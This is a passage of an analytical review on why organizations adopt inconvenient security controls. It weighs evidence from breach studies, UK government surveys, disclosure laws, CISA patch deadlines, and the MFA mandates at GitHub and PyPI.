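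It is therefore hard to separate the effect of a breach from the effect of having to announce it. Kim, Wang and Wu note in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) that researchers do not understand well how disclosure laws affect the way breached firms protect themselves. Bana and colleagues' result on press coverage suggests that publicity matters. If it does, records of disclosed breaches exaggerate how much a firm would learn from a breach that nobody else heard about.

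Outside demands could also explain the result. An insurer might refuse to renew a victim's policy until the victim installs endpoint security, or a regulator might require better access controls as part of a settlement. A demand that insurers made of every firm in an industry would affect both groups in the ransomware study, so the subtraction would largely remove its effect. A demand made only of victims would still affect the result, and it would then be wrong to infer that the victims' managers had changed their minds about security. The study includes no insurance or enforcement data that could show whether victims faced such demands.

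Finally, some of the adoption may be symbolic, meaning that organizations install products but hardly use them. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argued that some US hospitals adopt IT security more symbolically than others, which affects how much they benefit. A product database cannot show whether anyone reads the alerts or how many staff are exempt from the new login rules. Inconvenient controls are particularly prone to exemptions, because the people they slow down have a reason to ask for one.

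The evidence still favours the view that harmful, public breaches cause firms to do more about security. The ransomware and hiring studies use different records and different kinds of breach, and each compares victims with other firms over the same period. Neither study establishes how much of the change firms would have made without publicity or outside pressure, or how much protection the change gave them.

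### Whether acting early works better

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) tested whether controls bought after a breach protect an organization as well as those bought before one. They used data on 2,386 US healthcare organizations from 2005 to 2009 and classed investments as proactive or reactive only by whether they came before or after a breach. They analyzed the data with a hazard model, which estimates how the rate of security failures over time varies with an organization's characteristics.

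Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures. In a version of the model that measured investment in money, each additional unit was associated with a failure rate about 4 percent lower, while reactive investment made no detectable difference. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a seminar summary of the study, adds that proactive investment was associated with smaller breaches and lower costs for notifying patients. The benefits were larger for a whole state than for a single organization, which suggests that one hospital's precautions also protected others.

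In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson concluded that investing early reduces hospitals' security costs as well as their breaches. That is evidence against the theory that firms save money by waiting to learn which controls they need. But the cost estimate covered licences, installation and maintenance, not the time that doctors and nurses lose to extra login steps. It therefore leaves out much of what would deter a hospital from adopting controls whose main drawback is inconvenience.

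Investing after a breach may also be more effective than it looks, because a hospital that has already been breached may have older systems or more determined attackers, and may remain at higher risk whatever it buys. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for the fact that organizations choose whether to invest early, but no statistical adjustment can account for every hidden difference between them. The controls they studied were also fairly ordinary, such as antivirus software, firewalls, encryption and user authentication.

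Acting early helped less where the law required security measures, reducing the failure rate by about 1 percent instead of 4 percent. One possible explanation, according to the Temple summary, is that an organization facing a mandate may try to satisfy the rule instead of studying its own threats. Legal requirements were still associated with a much lower failure rate in the same model, at least for organizations that had invested little, so the smaller reduction does not mean that the requirements made hospitals less safe. Voluntary spending may achieve more per dollar than spending to comply, even if the law persuades many more organizations to spend.

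Gandal and colleagues studied the effect of early adoption across a whole economy. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020 and 2021, in which firms reported which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. The researchers analysed 993 firms that knew of security guidelines the government had issued in June 2017. Each additional measure was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident, but this simple comparison mixes up cause and effect, because firms that expect attacks adopt more measures and firms that have suffered one add more afterward.

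To separate them, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many measures a firm has but should not affect incidents in any other way. Their variable was whether a firm had fully implemented the 2017 guidelines, because a firm that had done so probably adopted its measures before the period the survey asked about. These firms had on average 1.1 more measures than the rest, and 42 percent of them had handled an incident, compared with 49 percent of the others. If the extra measures explain the whole 7-point gap, each one lowers the share of firms that handled an incident by about 6 percentage points. After adjusting for size, industry and online activity, they estimated a reduction of 4.7 points per measure.

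They also examined six basic measures together: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. For large firms with high revenues, online sales and cloud services, having all six reduced the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent. At least one of these, two-factor authentication, is inconvenient in the sense used here, but the researchers draw no conclusions about individual measures.

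The size of this effect is very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from a reduction of about 80 points to an increase of about 5. An "incident" in the survey could also be a failed attempt, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one reported any harm.

The researchers' instrument is full implementation of the guidelines, which they treat as a sign of vigilance. A more basic doubt is that a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or investigate odd behaviour sooner. If those habits prevent incidents, the estimated effect of the 20 measures wrongly includes theirs. The researchers consider it reasonable to assume that vigilance prevents incidents only through the precautions a firm takes. They separately acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guidelines because of an earlier incident, and calculate that this would make their estimate too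 small.

The two studies have different weaknesses but their results agree, so controls adopted early probably prevent some breaches. Neither study measures the effect of a separate network, or of blocking outbound traffic, on its own.

### What investors reward

Firms might act earlier if the stock market rewarded them for it. After a breach, a victim's share price often falls but tends to recover within days, according to NTU (2026), a university in Singapore. The temporary loss gives managers little reason to invest heavily in security. NTU argues that they do so anyway because investors, customers and regulators look for signs that a firm now takes security seriously, such as new systems or newly hired experts.

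This favours controls that outsiders can see. A firm has more to gain from announcing a certificate or a new head of security than from announcing that it now blocks outbound traffic.

Investors may also care more about security once another firm in the industry has suffered a major breach. In *Timing in Information Security*, Szubartowicz and Schryen collected 63 announcements of security investments by listed companies between 2000 and 2017. They compared each company's share price over three days with the price they would have expected from the market's movement. When firms announced investments they had already made, their shares did 1.8 percent worse than expected if no major incident had yet occurred in their industry, and 2.1 percent better if one had. When firms announced investments they only intended to make, their shares did 1.5 percent worse before an incident and 0.7 percent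 better after one.

These figures are too weak to show that share prices suffer when firms invest in security before a major incident, or benefit when firms wait until another company has had one. Only 14 of the announcements came after a major incident, and only 8 of those concerned completed investments. Share prices also varied widely within each group. Szubartowicz and Schryen report a test statistic of 2.98 for completed investments, which would be strong evidence of a difference, but recalculating it from their averages and standard deviations gives about 0.8, which is well within the range of chance. The announcements after an incident also tend to come from later years, when investors may have paid more attention to security anyway. The study also gives managers no reason to expect the stock market to reward them for adopting a control early.

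## What security managers say, and how far they copy other firms

Company records show that firms add security after a harmful breach, but they rarely show what persuaded managers to do so. Managers can name influences that a product database doesn't record, such as news of a competitor's serious breach. They may also misremember why the firm bought a control, or prefer to credit their own foresight. One British survey helps because it returns to the same organizations, so researchers can compare their stated reasons with what similar organizations later did.

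### Which controls British firms have

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities in late 2025. Controls that run in the background were much more common than controls that staff notice, except at large firms.

| Control | All businesses | Businesses with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
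| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% | 93% |
| Firewalls covering the whole network | 74% | 93% |
| Administrator rights for specific users only | 73% | 96% |
| Two-factor authentication | 47% | 90% |
| Separate Wi-Fi for staff and visitors | 38% | 85% |
| Security updates within 14 days | 34% | 73% |

The gap in adoption between malware protection and two-factor authentication is 34 percentage points among all businesses but only 3 among large ones. Inconvenience alone therefore does not explain well why so many firms lack two-factor authentication. Firms with fewer than ten employees dominate the overall figures, and only 3 percent of them had someone in an IT role looking after security.

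A firm that requires two-factor authentication for any network or application counts as having it, even if it protects only its payroll system. The list of controls leaves out blocking outbound traffic and separating internal networks. Separate Wi-Fi for visitors is the closest control to isolation on the list, and the share of large businesses that had it fell from 93 to 85 percent in a year.

In follow-up interviews, some managers described a trade-off between security and convenience. One, at a medium-sized transport firm, wanted basic protection but no measures that would "make it more difficult for people to do their jobs". Another, at a wholesale or retail firm, had pointed out that a customer-management program did not support multi-factor authentication, but the firm bought it anyway.

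### What managers name as the reason

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) covers 521 businesses, nearly all with at least 50 employees, and 273 charities, nearly all with incomes above £1 million. In mid-2025, interviewers asked them which factors had helped to improve their security over the past 12 months. Businesses most often named advice from outside experts (64 percent), and many named security incidents or outside requirements.

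| Factor named by businesses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents in general | 52% | 61% |
| Reports of incidents in their own sector | 41% | 51% |
| New regulatory requirements | 39% | 46% |
| Direct experience of incidents | 35% | 41% |
| New requirements from insurers | 33% | 41% |
| Information from customers | 25% | 33% |

More businesses named other organizations' incidents as an influence than named their own. This may reflect a good deal of proactive adoption, but respondents could choose several factors, and the average business chose about five, so the answers do not show which one was decisive. The comparison also favors other organizations' incidents, because only a business that has had an incident can name its own. About 82 percent had experienced one, often just a phishing email, and roughly half of those named direct experience as an influence.

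The increase since 2024 is also limited evidence, because respondents may simply have been readier to name influences of any kind. Attacks on major British retailers were in the news in 2025, and interviewees mentioned them without prompting, but every factor in the table rose by 6 to 10 points, including some that had nothing to do with the news.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In another question, the UK government asked how much certain groups had influenced a firm's actions on security. An incident at another organization in their sector had influenced 31 percent of medium-sized businesses and 52 percent of large ones a great deal or a fair amount, by their own account. That works out to about 35 percent of all businesses in the survey, well below the 51 percent who named sector incidents in the first question.

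News of a breach may do more to persuade directors than to inform security staff. One charity's manager said such stories gave them "ammunition internally" to use when asking for money. A manager may therefore get a control they already wanted because of a breach that taught the security team nothing new. Some organizations, however, responded to the news by checking their systems and deciding they were secure enough. DSIT and the Home Office found that the share of businesses training their staff in security stayed at 19 percent despite the publicity.

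### What organizations do after an incident

Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack in the past year, 61 percent told DSIT and the Home Office that they had done something to prevent another. The most common response was to train or inform staff (31 percent), followed by technical changes such as new antivirus software (29 percent). Most of these incidents did little harm, and the median cost of a firm's most disruptive one was £0. When an incident led to a material loss, such as lost files or money, 83 percent of businesses acted and 41 percent made technical changes, while 14 percent did nothing. Shaikh and Siponen's figure of 4 percent, from earlier rounds of the same survey, is far lower because it counted only increases in security spending.

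The survey also provides a rough test of whether firms act only after harm. About 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack, and 19 percent of those suffered a negative outcome, so about 8 percent of all businesses had a harmful incident during the year. If 41 percent of these made technical changes, that is a little over 3 percent of all businesses. Meanwhile, the share with two-factor authentication rose from 40 to 47 percent. Even if all those technical changes were adoptions of two-factor authentication, recent harmful incidents would explain only about half of the rise. The 7-point rise is uncertain by a few points, and some firms may have been responding to older breaches, but many of the new adopters probably had not had a recent harmful incident.

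Organizations look more reactive in the longitudinal survey. The UK government compared the first and second interviews of about 1,250 organizations on five basic controls: prompt updates, malware protection, firewalls, limited administrator rights and secured devices. Of the organizations that lacked at least one control at the first interview, 42 percent had all five at the second, while 23 percent of those that started with all five no longer had the full set. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 1.8. The higher this ratio, the more readily organizations gained the full set relative to losing it.

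The ratios differ according to what had happened to an organization before its first interview, leaving aside phishing.

| Practice | No incident | Incident without consequences | Incident with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five basic controls | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Security monitoring tools | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Assessing suppliers' security | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Following a recognized security standard | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

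Organizations that suffered consequences from an incident later improved the most, and the UK government concludes that organizations are generally reactive. Size probably does not explain the result for the five controls, because medium and large businesses had almost the same ratio. Organizations whose incidents had no consequences, which resemble near misses, improved less, and the government describes that improvement as unclear in its summary.

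This comparison is partly circular, because one of the consequences that put an organization in the last column is needing new measures to prevent further incidents. That column therefore includes organizations already inclined to respond. Organizations that watch their networks closely also detect more incidents, and they may be the most likely to add controls anyway. Even so, the pattern agrees with the ransomware study by Hajizada and colleagues, which used records of installed products instead of managers' answers.

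Organizations do not always keep the controls they adopt after an incident. A few imposed security requirements that legitimate suppliers could not meet. This disrupted departments such as gas fitting, so they lifted some of the restrictions and monitored those suppliers closely. Interviewees also listed attempts to lock down network ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data) among their less effective measures, which had given false reassurance or met resistance from users. A survey of what firms did after a breach can easily count controls that they later relaxed.

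### Plans to spend more

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored it and analyzed the results. IBM reports that 64 percent of the organizations planned to spend more on security after their breach, compared with 63 percent in 2024 and 49 percent in 2025.

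The three figures show no steady trend, falling by 14 points and then rising by 15. If the organizations were a random sample, chance would move each figure by about 4 points either way, which is too little to explain these changes. Breached firms are unlikely to have changed their minds so much and then changed them back, so the mix of organizations that took part may have changed instead.

Organizations may also plan to invest more after a breach without doing so. In Britain, 61 percent of the organizations in IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* planned to invest more after a breach. In the UK government's survey, 37 percent of businesses said their security budget had grown by more than inflation over the past year. The groups differ, since many businesses in the government survey had suffered no serious incident, but the comparison is a reason not to treat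 the 61 percent as completed spending.

More spending doesn't necessarily mean more inconvenience, either. In IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), the most common priorities for additional spending were planning and testing responses to incidents (67 percent) and detecting threats (51 percent). Neither has to slow daily work much, though identity and access management, which came third at 49 percent, may well do so.

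IBM also reports that 85 percent of organizations planned to spend more after learning what frontier AI models could do in cyberattacks. It takes this as evidence that organizations are acting on future risks instead of waiting for incidents, which would mean that more firms respond to a forecast than to a breach. However, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 85 percent as a share of breached organizations. If so, these firms had already had a breach when they heard the forecast, and their answers do not show how an unbreached firm would respond.

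IBM has a reason to prefer a high figure for planned security spending, because it sells security products and advertises some of them beside the report's findings. The security managers who answer the survey have a reason too. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says that security teams quietly use the study to justify next year's budget. These interests don't make the figures false.

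### Compliance and outside demands

Interview studies suggest that compliance influences security investment more than a list of incidents might indicate. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2016) studied how security chiefs manage investment and found that firms widely used frameworks, which are published sets of recommended controls and procedures. According to a summary by Hajizada and colleagues, these frameworks help firms organize their spending and support compliance, but do not show whether particular products make a breach less likely. Weishäupl and colleagues (2018) found that compliance obligations often drove investment decisions, and that firms' efforts to learn whether their investments worked were ad hoc and largely reactive.

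If firms learn this haphazardly, the economic case for waiting is weaker. A firm that never works out why an attack succeeded, or whether its last security purchase helped, suffers the first loss without learning which defenses it needs.

British managers gave similar accounts of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic technical controls. Some wanted it because clients asked for it, and others because insurance would be too expensive without it. The share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21 to 41 percent in a year, according to DSIT and the Home Office. Some businesses have the controls without the certificate. About 24 percent reported controls in all five of the scheme's areas, but only 5 percent said they adhered to Cyber Essentials.

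The longitudinal figures also suggest that certificates and controls have different causes. An incident made almost no difference to whether an organization took up a recognized standard, but it was associated with a large difference in the five controls. A likely explanation is that firms seek certificates when customers or insurers want them, whether or not they have had an incident.

### Learning from a breach, copying a practice and avoiding blame

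When a manager names "incidents in our sector" as an influence, the firm may have learned from those incidents, it may have copied other firms, or the manager may have feared blame. These motives may lead to the same control, but they have different implications for controls that are both inconvenient and rare.

A firm learns from another firm's breach when the breach changes its view of its own risk. Suppose intruders enter a retailer's network by persuading its help desk to reset a password. Another retailer with the same reset procedure now knows it has the same weakness, and can fix it even if no competitor has. Anthropic learned in this way when it searched its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Learning can spread a rare control quickly if the victim reveals enough about what went wrong. But several organizations told the UK government's interviewers that they suspected their suppliers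 of keeping incidents quiet.

Copying doesn't require a breach. Finding out which control works best is expensive, so a firm may assume that others have already done the work. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish information security managers that documented this herding in how firms chose security products. Copying can save money, but it can also make a practice look better tested than it is. If two firms evaluate a product and eight more buy it because those two did, an eleventh firm sees ten customers, only two of which evaluated the product. Copying also keeps a rare control rare, since there are few adopters to imitate.

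A manager who fears blame has good reason to match common practice and little reason to go beyond it. A breached firm looks negligent if it lacked a control that nearly every similar firm has, but unlucky if hardly any of them have it. In Britain, 90 percent of large businesses have two-factor authentication, so a large firm without it would have to explain why after a breach. Among the smallest firms, 43 percent have it, so a breached one could point out that most others did not have it either. Fear of blame also favors controls that outsiders can see. A manager at a small professional firm said of its leaders that "they just want to tell clients we are secure".

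About 35 percent of British businesses said that another organization's incident had influenced them, and 24 percent said the same of another organization adopting similar measures. By these answers, businesses seem to learn from others' incidents more than they copy others' controls. But few managers are likely to tell an interviewer that they copied other firms or wanted to protect themselves from blame, and the Finnish result suggests that copying is more common than the answers imply. Some managers who cited incidents may also have feared blame, because a well-known breach makes it harder to excuse the same weakness elsewhere. Reputation was a frequent motive in the UK government's interviews, especially among security teams and senior leaders.

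Researchers could tell the motives apart more easily by looking at cases where they would lead firms to act differently. A firm that adopts a rare control after a competitor's breach, and does not advertise it, has probably learned from the breach. If a firm waits until most competitors have the control, it is more likely to be copying them or afraid of blame. The surveys do not record the order in which competing firms adopted each control, so researchers cannot use them to determine the motive.

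### Whether a competitor's breach hurts or helps

Firms would have a stronger reason to respond to other firms' breaches if each breach lowered share prices across the industry. Jeong, Lee and Lim's *Information security breaches and IT security investments* (2019) tested this by examining how competitors' share prices reacted to 118 breaches and 98 announcements of security investments between 2010 and 2017.

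On the whole, competitors gained from a breach. Investors apparently expected customers to leave the breached firm, and this outweighed any worry that its competitors had the same weaknesses. The stock market therefore puts little pressure on managers to treat a competitor's breach as a warning. A firm might still improve its security to attract the customers who leave, but only if those customers can tell which firms are safer.

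Competitors also gained when a firm announced an investment in security. Jeong, Lee and Lim suggest this is because investors believe one firm's security makes the whole network safer. If investors are right, a firm can benefit from its competitors' controls without the expense and inconvenience of its own, which is the externality problem again.

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so they don't show what competitors do next. Jeong, Lee and Lim give the example of Walmart, whose chief information officer called for continuous testing and stronger network security after the 2013 breach at Target, a rival retailer. They also cite estimates that worldwide security spending grew by 7.9 percent in 2014 and 8.2 percent in 2015. Without the growth rate from before the breach, those estimates cannot show that it made other firms spend more.

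## What happened when controls were made compulsory

Managers often cite outside requirements as a reason for improving security, but researchers can't tell from their answers what they would have done otherwise. A new mandate allows a better test because it usually covers only some organizations and starts on a known date. Researchers can compare the organizations it covers with those it doesn't, or follow one group over time. The mildest mandates only require firms to disclose their breaches. Stricter ones require a particular control, or a repair by a fixed date, and the operator of a shared platform can lock out anyone who doesn't comply.

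### Disclosure laws

In September 2002, California became the first US state to require companies to tell customers when an intruder had reached their personal data. Every other state had followed by 2018. These laws let companies choose their own controls, but legislators expected the threat of public embarrassment and lawsuits to make companies protect themselves better.

Murciano-Goroff (2019) tested this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* by looking at how promptly companies updated the software that runs their websites. A web server usually sends its software version to every visitor, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, has stored this information since the 1990s. Updates are mostly free but inconvenient, because staff may have to take the site offline and rewrite pages that the update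 breaks.

The full collection covers 213,810 companies. Murciano-Goroff measured the effect of California's law by comparing firms based in California with firms elsewhere in the years up to 2005, when other states began to pass similar laws. The law also applied to out-of-state firms with Californian customers, so the study used businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and left out the states that border California.

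Among about 14,000 firms that used Apache, the most popular server software, the law made the Californian firms' software 0.33 months (about ten days) newer than it would otherwise have been, against an average age of 19 months. Different assumptions about firms that hid their version number give improvements of 1.7 to 2.7 percent. Firms with more than 250 employees responded more, by roughly a month and a half. Murciano-Goroff found no effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but that software reports only its major version, so the study would have missed routine security updates.

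The announcement of a serious flaw in Apache in July 2002 had a much more visible effect. Many firms inside and outside California updated at once, and the average age of their software dropped so sharply that Murciano-Goroff had to begin the analysis after that month. A specific warning about a weakness the firms knew they had seems to have motivated them more than a general threat of embarrassment.

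California was the only state in the comparison whose law changed, so the effects of anything else that happened there at the same time, such as the aftermath of the dot-com crash, would look like effects of the law. The usual margins of error are also unreliable when only one state's law changes.

Making software ten days newer probably gave firms little protection. In Murciano-Goroff's data, firms with older software were more likely to suffer a publicized hack. Murciano-Goroff reports that one extra month raises the odds by 18.5 percent, but the calculation uses the logarithm of age, so the figure applies when software becomes about 2.7 times as old. With that correction, the law's average effect would reduce the odds of a hack by about 0.3 percent, and its larger effect on big firms would reduce them by about 1.4 percent.

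Disclosure laws did more to spread encryption. Many of them excuse a firm from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted, and according to Murciano-Goroff, an earlier study by Miller and Tucker found that hospitals in states with this exemption encrypted more of their data. This is good evidence that firms respond to a specific reward. But encryption mostly runs in the background, so the finding is weak evidence that firms will accept inconvenience to get that reward.

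The evidence on the laws' wider effects is mixed. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates* reports that firms were more likely to increase their security investment after the laws passed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches* reports no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both results could be right if the extra investment prevented few breaches, or if the laws exposed breaches that firms would once have hidden.

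Disclosure laws may also be wrong to assume that customers will leave a firm that reports a breach. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, examined 302 stores of a retailer that had disclosed a breach and found no loss of revenue. This is only one retailer, but if customers generally keep buying, firms have much less to fear from disclosure than legislators supposed.

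### Patch deadlines for US agencies

The US government has been more demanding with its own agencies. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *BOD 22-01*, a directive ordering civilian federal agencies to fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA lists these flaws in a public catalogue, with a deadline for each. The first deadlines gave agencies two weeks to fix flaws identified that year and until May 2022 to fix older ones, according to ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits*. The deadlines bind only federal agencies, so other organizations can serve as a comparison group.

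Edwards made this comparison in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), a report for Bitsight, which rates organizations' security by scanning their systems from the internet. The scans covered more than a million organizations and about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. Federal agencies fixed 63 percent more of these flaws on time than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, other organizations fixed 34.2 percent on time and the agencies 53.6 percent, so even the agencies missed almost half of these deadlines.

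Edwards has no figures from before the directive, so the agencies may already have been faster by then. The report also shows that large organizations repair flaws sooner than small ones. Since many federal agencies are large, their size could explain some of the difference.

CISA's own figures, reported by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, show that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies. It fell by 31 percent at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but did not have to meet the deadlines. If federal agencies had improved only as much as these other bodies, their share of long-exposed flaws would have been about two and a half times as high as it was.

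CISA scanned both groups, so the gap probably did not arise because one group knew less about its own flaws. However, CISA was judging its own directive and did not publish either group's starting level. If federal agencies began with many more neglected flaws, they had more easy repairs to make.

The catalogue may also have led organizations outside the government to fix flaws faster. Edwards found that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Listed flaws tend to be more severe, which explains part of the difference, but even among critical flaws, organizations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times faster. For flaws of medium severity, the list made almost no difference. Attackers were already using the listed flaws, so organizations might have hurried to fix them even without CISA's encouragement.

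The directive achieved this without fines. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Under an earlier directive, *BOD 19-02*, CISA applies milder pressure by raising missed deadlines with the agency's senior leaders. This may work less well on a private company, whose leaders do not answer to the same government.

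In June 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 directive with one that sorts flaws by risk. According to the security company Tenable, agencies may have as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must also check whether intruders have already used them, but they can put off fixing the least dangerous ones. Publishing a list of urgent repairs does not seem to ensure that organizations make them. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully repaired only 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before.

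### New York's rule on MFA

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, went further and explicitly required MFA. Its cybersecurity regulation took effect in March 2017 and gave firms a year to introduce MFA for anyone who connected to their internal networks from outside. A firm could use another control if its chief information security officer approved it in writing as equally secure. A 2023 amendment extended the requirement to anyone using any of a firm's information systems, starting in November 2025, with narrower duties for small firms.

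Firms must certify every year that they comply, but some of these certificates have been wrong. In April 2021, National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million after the department found that the firm had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing MFA. That December, more than three years after the original deadline, the department warned that weaknesses in MFA were the most common security gap attackers exploited at financial firms.

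Enforcement cases and breaches show that some New York firms still had gaps in a control the rule clearly required, despite signing certificates of compliance. This evidence reveals failures, so it cannot show what share of firms complied.

### MFA on software platforms

A platform can check compliance automatically. GitHub, where developers store and share code, announced in May 2022 that everyone who contributed code would need MFA by the end of 2023. At the time of the announcement, only about 16.5 percent of its active users had it, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*. On npm, GitHub's service for distributing JavaScript packages, the figure was 6.44 percent. Most developers had not turned on MFA, even though it was free and their work made them unusually able to understand it.

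On 13 March 2023, GitHub began to make MFA compulsory for developers, group by group. Each selected user had 45 days to set it up and could postpone the reminders for up to a week, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub requires two-factor authentication for all developers* (2023). GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95 percent of the contributors selected in 2023 had enabled it by the following spring.

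GitHub chose which users to cover according to how much damage someone could do with their accounts, so the requirement excluded people who only commented on other developers' work. Among all active contributors, including these commenters, the number with MFA rose by 54 percent. That is a relative increase, and much less dramatic than the 95 percent figure. A starting share of 16.5 percent, for instance, would rise to only about 25 percent.

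When GitHub made MFA compulsory, it received a third fewer requests for help with MFA, although it had expected more. It had spent a year preparing and let people keep using text-message codes, which are familiar but less secure than other methods. It also asked users to check their setup after 28 days. GitHub says this helped 25 percent of them correct a mistake or replace a lost login method before they were locked out. These are GitHub's own figures, but they suggest that an operator with enough time and money can remove much of the inconvenience.

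The Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes free software written in Python, had fewer resources and more trouble. In July 2022, it announced that it would require MFA from the maintainers of the top 1 percent of its projects by downloads, and offered them 4,000 free hardware keys. Some developers objected that the PyPI and GitHub mandates threatened their productivity, according to TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing*. SoS-VO's *PyPI Mandates 2FA for Critical Projects, Developer Pushes Back* reports that one maintainer deleted his project and uploaded it again to remove the "critical" label that triggered the requirement.

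On 1 January 2024, PyPI extended its two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement to all users (Fiedler, *2FA Required for PyPI*, 2024). By August, about 80 percent of the people who had logged in that year had 2FA, and the rest could do nothing on the site until they enrolled (PyPI, *Safety & Security Engineer*, 2024). Around 140,000 users had 2FA, out of about 850,000 accounts. Measured across all accounts, adoption was therefore only about 16 percent, although nobody could publish software without 2FA.

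Many people were locked out of their accounts, and PyPI was slow to help them. In a forum thread started by oxy-zy (2024), one user who had lost their codes when their phone broke reported waiting more than three months. PyPI had a four-month backlog of account recoveries when it hired its first support specialist in July 2024. The specialist resolved 725 cases by the end of that year and 2,221 in 2025, and cut the usual wait for a first response to a day and a half, according to PyPI (2026). Not all of these users had lost access because of MFA, but even if they had, the 2025 cases would equal less than 2 percent of the users who had MFA in August 2024.

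Attackers still tried other methods after PyPI made MFA compulsory. PyPI (2025) describes a widespread phishing campaign against its users and another campaign that stole the tokens developers use to publish automatically. Phishing can defeat codes that users type in, so PyPI began asking people who relied on them to confirm logins by email as well. By the end of 2025, more than 52 percent of active users had phishing-resistant MFA. PyPI believes the original mandate greatly reduced the risk of stolen accounts, but it gives no count of takeovers before and after.

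These mandates required fairly little compared with isolation. *S3C2 Summit 2023-11* (2024), an account of a meeting of software companies, gives an idea of how much time a stricter version would take. One company had found that developers who had to confirm every code upload with MFA lost about 8 seconds each time. That is less than three minutes a day for a developer who uploads 20 times, but attendees still preferred to reserve MFA for important actions, and some companies were aiming for one confirmation a day.

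### Compliance without protection

Organizations have more room to adopt a control symbolically when no computer can check it. Angst and colleagues studied over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches over time. The hospitals they labelled symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, and their security investments did less to prevent breaches. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches in the sample. The technology helped when hospitals built it into their daily routines, though the benefits took time to appear.

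The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from the hospitals' characteristics and records and did not observe whether staff used the products. Some of those hospitals may have been trying sincerely with too few people, so the result is weak evidence of the managers' intentions.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) examined whether compliance improves security. The study is separate from their later work on early and late investment. It used data from 243 hospitals and a model in which compliance and breaches could affect each other. Among hospitals with mature security operations, compliance had no effect on actual security. The gains came "among the worst hospitals", according to a summary by Kroll (2014), a consultancy whose surveys supplied data for the study.

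A rule that sets a minimum would produce this pattern, since hospitals already above the minimum would only have extra paperwork to do. The pattern would be a poor reason to abolish the rule, because attackers often look for the weakest target. However, the study measured compliance as hospitals perceived it, so some of the mature hospitals may have overrated themselves, which would hide a real benefit.

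The compulsory minimum can also be very low. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review of the field, criticises the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes for requiring only simple antivirus and anti-malware tools from hospitals that used its services. NIST's much fuller guidelines were voluntary, and only 58 percent of hospitals adopted them.

### What makes a rule change practice

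A rule is much easier to enforce if someone other than the regulated organization can see whether it has complied. GitHub records whether an account has MFA, and CISA can detect many unpatched servers from the internet. California's disclosure law named no control that anyone could check, and it produced the smallest change of the mandates measured here. New York's rule named a control that could be checked, but it relied heavily on firms to certify their own compliance.

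Isolation is hard to check from outside. A scan from the internet can show which of a company's machines respond, but not which outside addresses an internal machine can contact. An inspector would need to test connections from inside the network and look for exceptions that staff had added since the last visit. None of the studies above covers an isolation mandate, so the high compliance on software platforms may not carry over to one.

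Without a deadline, people will put off an inconvenient control indefinitely. PyPI had supported MFA since 2019, but it still needed a deadline to get everyone who published software to use it. In Edwards's data, organizations generally repaired flaws faster when CISA's deadline was shorter, although CISA reserves its shortest deadlines for flaws that are urgent anyway. Tight deadlines seem to speed up repairs, but the typical repair still took much longer than the deadline allowed.

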